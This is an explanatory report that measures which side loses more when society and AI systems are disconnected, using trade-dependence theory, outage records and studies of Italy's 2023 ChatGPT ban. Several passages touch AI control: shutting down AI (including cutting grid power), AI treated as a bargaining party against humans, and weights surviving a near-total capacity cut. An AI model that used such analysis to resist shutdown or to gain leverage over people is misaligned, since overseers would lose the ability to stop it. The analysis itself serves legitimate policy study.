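# Measuring who loses more when society and its AI systems are disconnected

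## Sensitivity, vulnerability and the cost of breaking a link

Businesses, governments and households use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of their work, including answering customers, writing software, screening payments and helping to plan deliveries. The AI systems in turn depend on data centres with electricity and large numbers of specialised chips, and on people to build, cool and repair the machines. A disconnection can stop AI services from reaching society, stop electricity, parts and labour from reaching the AI systems, or do both at once. Each side then loses something, but the two losses can differ greatly in size, in how fast they arrive and in how long they last.

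Scholars of international trade faced the same measurement problem long before AI, when they asked which of two countries would suffer more if they stopped trading. The volume of trade is not enough to determine this, since one country may replace its lost imports within weeks while the other has nowhere else to buy. They therefore distinguish two quantities. Sensitivity is how much a side loses before anyone changes policy or methods. Vulnerability is how much it still loses after adapting as well as it can, including any losses from adapting itself.

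### Two countries that import the same share of oil

The standard account of the distinction comes from the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of *Power and Interdependence* (1977; fourth edition 2012). The chapter first separates interdependence from interconnectedness. Countries are interconnected whenever money, goods, people or messages flow between them. They are interdependent only if the flows have costly effects on both. A country that imports all its oil is likely to depend on it far more than another country depends on imported furs, jewellery and perfume of the same value. Interdependence doesn't require both sides to welcome the relationship, so Keohane and Nye include the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union.

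They define sensitivity as "liability to costly effects imposed from outside before policies are altered". It covers both how quickly a change in one country brings costs in another and how great those costs are. Their main example is the oil price rises of the 1970s. The United States was less sensitive than Japan because it imported a smaller proportion of its petroleum, but its prices still jumped and drivers queued at filling stations. A new energy policy can take years or decades to put in place, so the early costs of an oil price rise mostly reflect sensitivity.

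Vulnerability is the liability to suffer costs from outside events "even after policies have been altered". Two countries that each import 35 percent of the petroleum they need look equally sensitive to a price rise, but if only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. In the late 1960s, for example, both the United States and Britain were exposed to speculators and foreign central banks who might move out of dollars or sterling. The United States could change the rules of the monetary system at a cost it found tolerable, and it did so in August 1971.

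An import share alone does not show how vulnerable a country is, though it is often read that way. The United States imported about 85 percent of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but Keohane and Nye warn that this figure by itself suggests only that sensitivity may be high. Measuring vulnerability requires working out how much money and time substitutes would take. The same caution applies to figures on how many firms use AI, or on what share of a company's code it writes. These figures measure exposure, but they don't show what the firms would do in the month after losing AI.

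Both sides' alternatives matter, as the grain trade of 1972 to 1975 illustrates. Soviet purchases drove up American grain prices sharply, so the American economy was highly sensitive to them, and the Soviet Union was sensitive to the supply of American surpluses. But the United States had tolerable alternatives to selling: government storage, lower prices at home, and more food aid abroad. The main Soviet alternative to buying was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The Soviet Union was therefore much more vulnerable than the United States, which would not have been clear from grain prices alone.

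Keohane and Nye also drew the distinction as a pair of graphs. Each graph plots the costs that an outside event, such as an oil price rise, imposes over time on three countries, A, B and C. In the first graph, no country changes its policy. Country A's line starts somewhat above B's and far above C's, and C's line falls even without a policy change, perhaps because higher oil prices gradually reduce consumption and therefore imports. The area under a country's line is its total sensitivity over the period. In the second graph, each country tries to change its policy. Country A acts at the start of the second period, for instance by developing new energy sources at home, and by the third period its line has fallen almost to zero. B and C can do much less. Country A is therefore more sensitive than B but much less vulnerable.

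The vertical axis of these graphs shows only the costs that the outside event imposes, so the area under A's line leaves out what A pays for rationing or for expensive domestic wells. Yet Keohane and Nye's text treats exactly those domestic costs, together with the political willingness to bear them, as the measure of vulnerability. A usable measure has to count both the imposed costs and the domestic ones. Willingness also matters when inferring vulnerability from past events, because a country that could adapt cheaply but fails to agree on how will still show a long, high line. American efforts to form an energy policy after 1973, for example, stalled for lack of domestic agreement.

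### From the graph to a loss curve

The same picture works for a disconnection, with a different scale on the vertical axis. A loss curve gives a side's loss at each moment after the cut as a share of its normal activity. The area under the curve over a stated period is the cumulative loss. The simplest useful curve starts high and fades at a steady proportional rate:

L(t) = L₀ × e^(−t/τ)

Here L₀ is the loss just after the cut, t is the time since the cut, and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the time constant, which sets how fast the loss fades. After one time constant about 37 percent of the initial loss remains, and after three about 5 percent. Adding up the loss from the cut to the end of a period of length T, which in calculus means integrating L(t) from 0 to T, gives

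cumulative loss = L₀ × τ × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

If T is much shorter than τ, the loss has barely begun to fade and the total is close to L₀ × T, so the side with the deeper initial loss is worse off. If T is much longer than τ, the total approaches L₀ × τ. Depth and duration then count equally, so a loss that is half as deep but takes twice as long to fade adds up to the same total.

In this example with invented numbers, the two sides are called Fast and Slow for how quickly they recover. Fast loses 40 percent of its normal activity at the moment of the cut and recovers with a time constant of 2 weeks. Slow loses only 10 percent but recovers with a time constant of 20 weeks. The table gives their cumulative losses in percent-weeks, where one percent-week is the loss of 1 percent of normal activity for one week.

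| Period after the cut | Fast (L₀ = 40%, τ = 2 weeks) | Slow (L₀ = 10%, τ = 20 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 31.5 | 9.8 |
| 4 weeks | 69.2 | 36.3 |
| 10 weeks | 79.5 | 78.7 |
| 52 weeks | 80.0 | 185.1 |

After one week, Fast has lost more than three times as much as Slow. The two curves cross just over three weeks after the cut, and from then on Slow is losing more at every moment, but its total loss does not overtake Fast's until shortly after week ten. Over a year, Slow loses more than twice as much. Slow also has a longer recovery time, meaning the time a side takes to return to a stated share of its earlier level. It takes about 14 weeks to return to 95 percent, while Fast takes about 4. Which side loses more therefore depends on the period measured, and after one month Fast's total loss is still the larger.

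Adapting changes a side's curve but also has a price. Suppose Slow can buy a substitute that cuts its time constant from 20 weeks to 5, starting on the first day, at a price equal to 60 percent-weeks of its own activity. Over a year, the substitute reduces Slow's loss from 185 percent-weeks to 50, or 110 including the price. Over ten weeks, it reduces the loss from 79 to 43, but the price brings the total to 103, so Slow does better by doing nothing. Slow's vulnerability is therefore 110 over a year and 79 over ten weeks, and the ten-week figure equals its sensitivity. A side's vulnerability over a given period can never exceed its sensitivity over that period, because it can always choose to do nothing.

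Real losses may not follow this shape. A country with ninety days of oil in its tanks may feel little until they run low, so its loss climbs before it falls. Other losses never fade to zero. If the loss settles at a floor F, the cumulative loss becomes F × T + (L₀ − F) × τ × (1 − e^(−T/τ)), and over a long enough period the first term exceeds the second. Keohane and Nye add in a footnote that later costs call for a discount rate, which makes a distant loss count for less than an immediate one. Discounting hardly matters for a cut that lasts months, since a rate of 5 percent a year takes less than 2 percent off Slow's loss over the year, but over decades it could determine which side loses more.

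### Dependence as the cost of leaving

The idea that breaking a link reveals what it was worth is older than the 1977 book. In *Joseph S. Nye Jr*, an obituary of his co-author, Keohane (2025) writes that the two were inspired by the economist Albert O. Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). According to Eichengreen, in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*, Hirschman's book received a single brief summary in a political science journal when it appeared, and other economists rarely if ever cited it; the field it began is now called geoeconomics.

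Hirschman's central observation is that a country's dependence on trade equals its gain from trade, because that gain is what a stoppage would take away. If trade raises national income from 100 to 120, the country loses 20 from a stoppage once its economy has had time to adjust. The loss may well be larger in the first months, because the country has closed the workshops that once made the goods it now imports and cannot reopen them quickly.

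The political scientist David Baldwin used Hirschman's account to criticise Keohane and Nye. *Interdependence and power* (Baldwin, 1980) traced two meanings of "dependence" through several centuries of ordinary and scholarly English: being affected by something, and needing something that one could give up only with great loss. Baldwin argued that writers on world affairs had long used the second meaning, and that the clearest way to state it is as an opportunity cost, the value of what a party gives up by severing the relationship. On this view, vulnerability is what dependence always meant, and "sensitivity interdependence" is a misleading label for being affected. He pointed out that alcohol can strongly affect a person who is not an alcoholic, and that American caviar prices may follow prices abroad without anyone concluding that America depends on caviar.

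Baldwin's most substantial objection comes from the economist Richard Cooper, who noticed that sensitivity and the value of trade can move in opposite directions. Buyers who can easily switch between domestic and foreign goods respond strongly to small price differences, but for the same reason they would lose little if the foreign goods vanished. This is a good objection to any measure that treats responsiveness as dependence. A firm that moves its work between AI suppliers whenever prices change is highly responsive to each supplier but barely dependent on any of them. The objection has less force against Keohane and Nye, who define sensitivity in terms of costly effects on a society and say that their definition differs from Cooper's. The distinction still holds, and Baldwin himself was content to keep it under another name, "mutual sensitivity".

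Baldwin's insistence on asking who depends on whom, and for what, is more useful for measurement. Someone with only one drugstore within fifty miles depends on it, while someone with ten within walking distance does not depend on any one of them. Baldwin objects to the phrase "no alternative", arguing that there is always an alternative and that people mean they cannot or will not make the sacrifice it requires. Measuring dependence also requires knowing how badly people want the thing. Someone who cornered the market in Brussels sprouts would make few people dependent, because most could go without.

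He acknowledged two difficulties that also apply to AI. First, opportunity costs are counterfactual. They depend on what would happen if the link broke, which nobody can observe directly while it holds. Second, different kinds of loss have no common unit. Money can be used to compare the loss of oil with the loss of machinery, but it is much less useful for comparing either with a loss of military security or cultural life. Expressing each side's loss as a share of its own normal activity allows both curves to be plotted on one chart, but it does not establish that 10 percent of one side's activity matters as much as 10 percent of the other's.

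Baldwin's favourite illustration is a story that Angell (1914), in *The Foundations of International Polity*, says he read in a book of adventure. Two men are in a leaking boat in a heavy sea, far from shore. One needs all his strength to row, and the other needs all his to bail. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder, and the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. For Baldwin, the story contains nearly everything the concept requires: the men divide the labour, each trades his work for the other's, both stay alive as a result, and each would lose enormously by ending the arrangement. The dependence is unpleasant, and both men have to adjust to it.

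Angell, who wanted to show that conquest was no longer profitable, concluded that force becomes ineffective to the degree that interdependence is complete. His boat, with one man rowing and the other bailing, is a special case because both men lose everything at about the same time. If the shore were within easy reach, the rower might make it alone before the boat filled, while a bailer who could not row would drift. If the bailer instead had spare oars and the strength to alternate between rowing and bailing, the imbalance might reverse. In each version the men do the same work for each other as before, and only their alternatives have changed. Keohane and Nye are cautious about whether the man with the better alternative could then dictate terms, and call such an advantage a first approximation of bargaining strength.

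### From states to AI systems

Much of this applies unchanged to AI, especially on society's side. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how firms should manage their reliance on AI, recommends that a firm list every AI component behind each of its important services and rate each component's criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how severely the component's failure would damage the service, and substitutability is how easily the firm could carry on without it. A component is "degradable" if the service could fall back on a manual process or a simple rule-based program before the disruption exceeded what the firm can tolerate, and "irreducible" if no workable fallback exists. Criticality roughly corresponds to sensitivity, and substitutability bears on vulnerability. The paper also identifies a practical obstacle that oil importers did not face. Firms often do not know where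 they use AI, because it arrives inside a vendor's product or because a technical team builds it into a workflow without recording it.

Baldwin's question about scope applies here too. A hospital that uses one company's model when three rivals sell an equivalent depends little on that company, like the person with ten drugstores, but it may still depend heavily on AI as a whole. Cutting off one supplier will produce quite a different curve from cutting off all of them.

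The analogy needs more care on the AI side, where it is less clear who the other party is. States are not perfectly unified either, and Keohane and Nye note that internal divisions can weaken a large state against a smaller one, but a state has a government that can answer for it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses game theory to study whether mutual need would keep relations between humans and AI good for both. It defines the AI side as the whole population of systems in use, including copies and variants of the same model. Most of the results treat that population as a single bargaining party, though a separate part of the analysis lets the variants compete. Mohseni says that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the other party is whoever controls it. Part of the AI side's loss is then a loss to a company or a government agency.

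Mohseni's model contains a simple counterpart to the AI side's loss. A number θ (theta), between 0 and 1, gives the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep if humans no longer received the resources that sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. At θ = 0 the AI depends on humans fully, and at θ = 1 it does not need them at all. The fraction it would lose, 1 − θ, corresponds to the height of a loss curve. θ does not measure duration, so a system that would stop within a minute and one that would wear out over ten years could have the same θ. Mohseni also distinguishes how well off each party would be if the two had never met from how well off it would be if they failed to agree. This matters for society's curve because people who lose AI do not simply return to the world before AI, since they may have let go of the staff, skills and equipment that made that world work.

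Baldwin defines the cost of breaking a relationship by the values of the parties, but an AI system may have no values, or none that a disconnection could harm. Mohseni infers preferences from what systems reliably do and makes no claim about their inner states. A study can measure lost activity also without claims about inner states, but the result should not be treated as a measure of harm to the system. Measuring harm would require an account of what counts as a loss for an AI.

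The biggest difference between AI systems and states is that an AI system can be stored, whereas a country that loses its food imports cannot suspend its population until trade resumes. An operator (the company or agency that runs an AI system and can switch it off) can save the system's weights, the numbers that training produced, and load them onto working hardware a year later. The system does nothing during that year, so its loss stays at 100 percent and totals 5,200 percent-weeks over 52 weeks, many times any figure in the table above. Yet the restarted system may do everything it did before. The fading curve doesn't fit this case, because the loss stays constant until somebody restores the power and restarts the system, and then disappears almost at once. Copies complicate the count further, because the same weights can run in several data centres, and a cut that stops every machine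 in one of them may leave the others working normally.

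## Defining the cut and the two sides

A disconnection can be anything from losing one chatbot for an afternoon to losing every AI system in a country for good, so anyone drawing a loss curve first has to say which disconnection they mean. They have to specify what stops flowing, how much AI the cut covers, how much warning people get, how long the cut lasts, and which activity the loss is measured as a share of. For the AI side, they also have to decide what counts as a loss.

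### Four kinds of cut

In a switch-off, people turn the AI systems off and users lose the service at the same moment, so both sides' losses begin together. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes switching the systems off as fairly straightforward while they stay inside data centres. It would be much harder once they had spread to personal computers, and one option might then be to shut down parts of the electricity grid. Society would then lose lighting and refrigeration too, and an estimate of dependence on AI should leave those losses out.

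News reports may also use "shutting down AI" for a milder measure. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) proposes that governments ban the largest training runs, the computations that produce new models, while existing models keep serving users. Powering off the chips is a last resort in that plan because it would also end the economic benefit of existing models. A training ban isn't a disconnection in the sense used here, because it leaves today's exchange between society and AI in place. Turning off one machine isn't always a switch-off either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that stopping a component is different from stopping the process it belongs to. Other copies may keep running, and people may already have acted on what the system produced.

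In a service cut, an operator or a government withholds AI services while the machines keep running. This happened in June 2026 to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Customers lost access first, and any lost sales for Anthropic followed. The order did not affect the company's data centres, and its other models stayed available.

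In an upkeep cut, the power stays on but people stop repairing the machines and stop supplying parts. The operator loses first, as machines fail and spares replace them. Users may notice nothing until the remaining machines can no longer meet demand. How long that takes depends on the hardware, and society can use the time to prepare.

In a full cut, services stop reaching society and supplies stop reaching the machines at the same time. The first hour looks like a switch-off, since both sides lose at once. After a switch-off, the operator still has the electricity, parts and technicians needed to restart, but after a full cut somebody must first restore these supplies. Losses from a full cut can therefore start at the same level as those from a switch-off but last months longer.

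On 3 September 2026, a small outage at a computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had first effects close to those of a full cut. It hit SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot. Some Grok services failed for about three and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), and the company apologised to other firms that use its machines. SpaceXAI got everything running again, so it evidently still had what it needed for repairs.

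### One model, one provider or all of them

The June order covered two models, so a customer could move to another Claude model. Switching would not have helped on the morning of 3 September, when seven Claude models failed together, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex also had trouble, so people working with coding agents could not turn to the obvious rivals. Outages at one provider are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three to go down at once.

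The title of Cornelißen's article, which translates as "Three hours without ChatGPT, Claude and Grok", somewhat overstates the shared outage. Anthropic's incident lasted nearly three hours, but Xinhua reports that OpenAI's first fault ran from 14:43 to 15:17 GMT and locked out only some users. A second period of errors followed, but Xinhua does not give its times. Nobody has confirmed a common cause. These outages are good evidence that a fallback can fail at the same time as the service it is meant to replace, but weak evidence about losing all frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) for a long period.

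Most outage statistics describe single services, and adding them up can mislead. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis of US user complaints by the internet-measurement company Ookla, which counted a disruption whenever a service received more than ten times its usual daily number of complaints. In the first quarter of 2026, Ookla found 51 such days across four services: 39 for Claude, seven for Google's Gemini, three for Microsoft's Copilot and two for ChatGPT. A date on which two services were disrupted counts twice. The three services other than Claude had only 12 disrupted days between them, so two or more services can have been disrupted on the same date at most 12 times, and all four at most twice. The total of 51 therefore greatly overstates the exposure of a firm able to use any of the four.

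The widest scope is all machine learning, including older programs built into other products, such as spam filters and software that scores card payments for fraud. Cutting off every frontier model would leave these running. Society's loss grows as the scope widens, and it may grow faster than the amount of AI removed, because each wider cut also removes systems that people could have fallen back on.

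### Notice, duration and the prospect of return

The June order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time and took effect immediately, so customers had no time to prepare. With six months' warning, a firm could have retrained staff or signed a contract with one of Anthropic's rivals, and an operator facing an upkeep cut could have stockpiled spare parts. Money spent on such preparation before a cut counts toward vulnerability, like any other cost of adapting.

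Access returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. Customers could not have known that in advance, though the company called the order a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access quickly. Expecting a quick return discourages people from adapting. In the previous section's invented example, Slow's substitute is worthwhile only if the cut lasts longer than about fifteen weeks. If Slow expects the link back within a month, it makes sense to wait. But if it keeps expecting the link back within a month throughout a year-long cut, it loses far more than it had to.

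Most of the evidence concerns brief cuts. *AIDA*, a registry of AI outages (Wu, 2026), records 709 disruptions lasting between one hour and one day at 17 developers of AI models from January 2025 to October 2026. They lasted under four hours on average. A nineteen-day suspension is longer than any of these, as is any cut that would give firms a reason to rehire staff.

Applying short-run costs to a long period is risky, even in an estimate with clearly stated assumptions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the cost of a scenario in which AI systems destabilise power grids, leaving between 5 and 15 percent of electricity demand in the European Union and the United States unmet for three months. The function, region, share and duration are all explicit, so a reader can check or change them. But the cost of $10,000 to $15,000 for each missing megawatt-hour comes from outages of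 8 to 16 hours. Over three months, that cost might fall as people bought generators and shifted their working hours, or rise as savings and supplies ran out.

### Listing the functions

The choice of function can determine whether an outage causes any loss. Wu studied automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both their trades and the new trading programs they release. Wu estimates that the number of addresses releasing a new program falls to 67 percent of normal on the day of an eight-hour AI disruption, is at 66 percent two days later, and rebounds on the third day. Programs already in place keep trading as usual. They have to react within milliseconds, and a call to a language model in the cloud takes several seconds, so AI plays no part in live trading.

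An estimate for "automated trading" could therefore be a loss of one-third or no loss. The one-third figure is also an average over everyone, because the blockchain doesn't show which traders subscribe to which AI provider or who switched to another during the outage. A trader who relied on the failing service probably lost more.

Organisations that plan for emergencies already make lists of this kind, under the name business impact analysis. RiskTemplate's *Business Continuity* (2026) suggests asking of each function whether it relies on AI, what the AI does, and what would happen after 1, 4 and 24 hours without it. It also asks whether a manual fallback exists and whether anyone has tested it. For a disconnection, the list should run to a month as well, and can take four steps:

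1. Name each function by an output that somebody wants, such as "genuine card payments approved", and record its normal level.
2. Grade the AI's part: none, assisting a person, doing most of the work, or doing all of it.
3. Record who could take over, and whether they still do the task regularly, once did it, or have never done it.
4. Estimate the share of normal output lost after an hour, a day and a month, first with no changes and then with the best available fallback.

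Step 4 gives three points on each of two loss curves, one for sensitivity and one for vulnerability. The table shows the no-changes figures for an imaginary bank.

| Function | AI's part | Who could take over | Lost after an hour | After a day | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving genuine card payments | Scores every payment | A rule-based program that starts automatically | 5% | 5% | 5% |
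| Answering customers | Does most of the work | A small team that still takes calls | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Releasing new software | Writes most of the code | Programmers who are out of practice | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The software row starts at zero because finished code is still waiting for release. If the bank had looked only at the first hour, it would have ranked software as its safest function.

Naming the output in step 1 guards against counting a poor fallback as a full recovery. *When AI Fails, Everything Fails Differently*, from the Business Continuity Institute, describes a fraud detector that fails over to a rule-based backup. The system is running again within hours, but the backup has a false positive rate of 70 percent and refuses the cards of thousands of legitimate customers who are travelling. A measure of uptime would show almost no loss. *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the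 Critical Path*, from Risk and Resilience Hub, notes that impact analysis works for traditional software because the same inputs always produce the same outputs. AI systems are less predictable, so the bank should take its baseline for normal output from many cases over several weeks.

### What counts as a loss for the AI side

The AI side consists of the systems inside the chosen scope and the machines that run them. Its most measurable loss is running capacity, measured as the share of the computing available to those systems before the cut that no longer has power or works. An operator can read this from electricity meters and equipment logs. The measure applies equally to a company's model and a government's, and it requires no theory of what an AI system wants.

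Capacity also has a market price. SpaceX rents its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). That is about $41 million a day. The deal also shows why the operator's revenue, the second possible measure, is harder to interpret. If Colossus 1 lost power, Anthropic would lose the use of the machines, but whether SpaceX lost the rent would depend on the contract. Customers who pay by the year might keep paying through either an outage or a service cut. Revenue is a useful measure for an investor or a finance ministry, but it captures losses to companies, and a system that a government agency runs for itself may earn none.

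The third measure is progress toward goals, which applies only if the system has goals. Continued operation might help some systems achieve other ends, but Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this depends on the system and the constraints around it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers an AI built to seek its own shutdown. Stopping such a system would reduce its running capacity to zero but achieve its goal, so the AI side would lose everything by one measure and gain by the other. The paper also raises the concern that people might come to depend heavily on such an AI before it managed to shut itself down, in which case society's loss would be severe.

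Running capacity is also an imperfect measure. It counts a chip that serves a hospital the same as one that repeats a pointless calculation. It would barely change under a ban on training if operators moved the chips to serving users, although the ban would halt the development of new models. It is also a poor measure of whether AI systems would survive. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A cut that destroyed 99.9 percent of capacity could therefore leave a working copy with all its abilities, though it could serve only a small number of users.

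### Putting both sides in the same cut

The easiest mistake is to measure society's loss from one disconnection and the AI side's loss from a different one. In the table below, which again uses invented numbers, one provider runs a fifth of all AI capacity. Its customers can mostly switch to rivals, so society loses little when only that provider fails.

| Cut | Society's loss on the first day | AI side's loss of running capacity on the first day |
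|---|---|---|
| One provider withholds its services | 2% | 0% |
| One provider's data centres lose power | 2% | 20% |
| All providers withhold their services | 15% | 0% |
| All AI data centres lose power | 15% | 100% |

The two sides' losses should be compared for the same cut. If every data centre loses power, AI systems stop completely and society loses 15 percent, so the AI side loses less than seven times as much. Comparing the AI side's 100 percent loss in that cut with the 2 percent society loses in an outage at one provider would wrongly raise the ratio to fifty. The opposite mistake is to pair society's 15 percent with the AI side's zero loss when a single provider's service is cut, which makes AI appear hardly to need society.

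Both figures have to come from the same row and cover the same period. An upkeep cut would show almost no loss for either side on the first day, so adding one to the table would require a much longer period for every row.

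## Measuring society's immediate losses from outages and bans

Data on the effects of the first days of a cutoff have to come from times when people suddenly lost AI they were using. Outages cause this fairly often, and government bans occasionally do. Researchers have closely studied one ban, Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023. Their estimates range from a severe loss to a small gain, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured and for how long.

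### From an interruption to a loss curve

The cut has to be sudden. If people see it coming, they finish urgent work early or line up a substitute, so the loss begins before the cut does. The cause of the cut should also be unrelated to the output. If a provider fails because a big deadline has sharply increased demand, that day's output would have been unusual even without the outage.

Output rises and falls for other reasons too, such as holidays, so researchers need a comparison group of similar people who kept their access. The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

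effect of the cut = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Suppose Italian programmers complete 100 tasks in the week before a ban in Italy and 80 in the week after, while French programmers go from 100 to 95. The Italians' output fell by 20, but 5 of that probably comes from whatever slowed the French, which leaves 15 as the estimated effect of the ban. This estimate is right only if both groups' output would have changed by the same amount without the ban, which nobody can observe directly. Researchers can check whether the two groups' output moved together before the ban, and they can run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for a date when nothing happened and should give a result near zero.

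Repeating the calculation for each day after the cut and dividing by normal output gives points on society's loss curve. These points measure sensitivity only until people change how they work. People start adapting within hours, so only the earliest points come close to measuring it.

Researchers can study a national ban by comparing people inside the country with people across the border, but those inside can find ways around it. A worldwide outage is harder to evade, but it hits all of a provider's customers at once, so there are no unaffected customers to compare them with. Researchers can instead compare the hours of an outage with ordinary hours, as Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) did for stock trading in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* According to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng and Lin teach, trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was roughly 6 percent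 below average during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. The drop is good evidence that investors were already using ChatGPT to trade, but it's a poor measure of what they lost, because the trades they didn't make may have been worth nothing.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On Friday 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked connections from Italian internet addresses and restored access on 28 April. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so these studies describe an early stage of adoption.

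Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported results within three weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban. They followed over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They report in the abstract that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

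The 50 percent figure covers only the publishing of releases, meaning finished versions of a program for others to install, by developers who listed an employer or other organisation on their profiles. On an average day, 2.4 percent of these developers published a release. On the Monday and Tuesday after the ban, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to Austria and France. The total number of actions these developers took on GitHub did not clearly change, and developers who listed no organisation showed no clear change on any measure. The 50 percent estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from a fall of about a tenth to one of about nine-tenths.

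Over the next three business days the difference was small and statistically insignificant. If developers had only postponed their releases, those days should have been busier than usual. The estimates show no such rebound, although developers might have combined two delayed updates into one. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose after the ban. So did use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought developers had probably lost the time setting up ways around the ban. If so, the 50 percent drop mostly reflects time spent adapting, and it shows little about how well people program without ChatGPT.

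Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after. The main outcome was whether a developer produced anything on a given day, which normally happened on 23 percent of days. The ban had no significant effect on this overall. Developers did close fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), with a fall of 0.45 percentage points, or about a third of the normal rate.

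Less experienced developers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days without it, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. The gain shrank over the following days. Experienced developers' overall output did not change significantly. Neither placebo test, one using the previous week and the other the week before Easter 2022, reproduced this pattern, which makes holidays or chance a less likely explanation.

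Kreitmeir and Raschky explain the gain by arguing that ChatGPT had been giving beginners bad code. They cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users missed the errors 39 percent of the time. They also say that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. The bad-code explanation depends on how poor the models of 2023 were, so the gain is weak evidence of what beginners would lose today.

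*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a much longer period around the same ban. It follows 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks afterward. Its measure of productivity adds up new projects, saved changes to code ("commits") and proposals to merge changes into a project ("pull requests"). Productivity fell by 6.4 percent when Italians lost access, and less experienced developers accounted for most of the effect. Developers' use of programming languages new to them fell by 8.4 percent. When access returned, activities such as reviewing and discussing other people's code rose by 9.6 percent.

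Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, looked at share prices instead of work. They rated each firm's exposure by how many of its tasks ChatGPT could do or assist with, and matched Italian firms with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. The more exposed Italian firms underperformed by about 9 percent during the ban. The effect was largest for smaller and newer firms.

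| Study | Who | Period after the ban | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Developers listing an organisation | 2 business days | Chance of publishing a release | −50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | All developers in the sample | 4 working days | Chance of any output in a day | No clear change |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Less experienced developers | First 2 business days | Chance of any output in a day | About +10% |
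| Bonabi and colleagues | All developers in the sample | 4 weeks | Projects, commits and pull requests | −6.4% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | More exposed listed firms | 4 weeks | Relative share price | About −9% |

### Why one ban gave both gains and losses

The length of the window probably explains a good part of the difference between the GitHub studies. Bonabi and colleagues argue that software goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback, so four days can miss most of the effect. A beginner without ChatGPT might write more code in the first few days and only later get stuck on a bug. The choice of outcome might also matter, since a yes-or-no measure doesn't capture how much someone produces in a day. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they used counts.

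The 2024 paper's finding of "no significant effect" also doesn't rule out a loss. Given the paper's margin of error, the overall change had to exceed about 6.4 percent of the normal rate to count as significant. Bonabi and colleagues happened to find a loss of that size using a different measure. A short study could easily miss such a loss, even with 36,000 people.

A small loss that lasts can also add up to more than a large, brief one. A 50 percent fall in output on two of a week's five working days is a loss of 20 percent-weeks, while a 6.4 percent fall for four weeks is a loss of about 26. Comparing only the worst days would reverse that order. The two figures count different kinds of output, so this comparison doesn't rank the studies.

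All three GitHub papers average over everyone in the sample, including people who had never opened ChatGPT. If a fifth of Italian developers relied on it and nobody else lost anything, an average fall of 6.4 percent would mean a fall of 32 percent among the developers who relied on it. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that there was no reliable data on how widely people used ChatGPT, so this correction is a guess.

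The ban was also incomplete. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as a programmer types, stayed available throughout, and anyone with a VPN could still reach ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore call their estimates a lower bound. They also list Google's Bard among the alternatives, but Bertomeu and colleagues report that it did not open in Europe until July. Bonabi and colleagues tested for switching and VPN use and concluded that neither materially affected their results. But everyone in these studies could still use other AI tools, so the estimates don't measure the loss of all AI.

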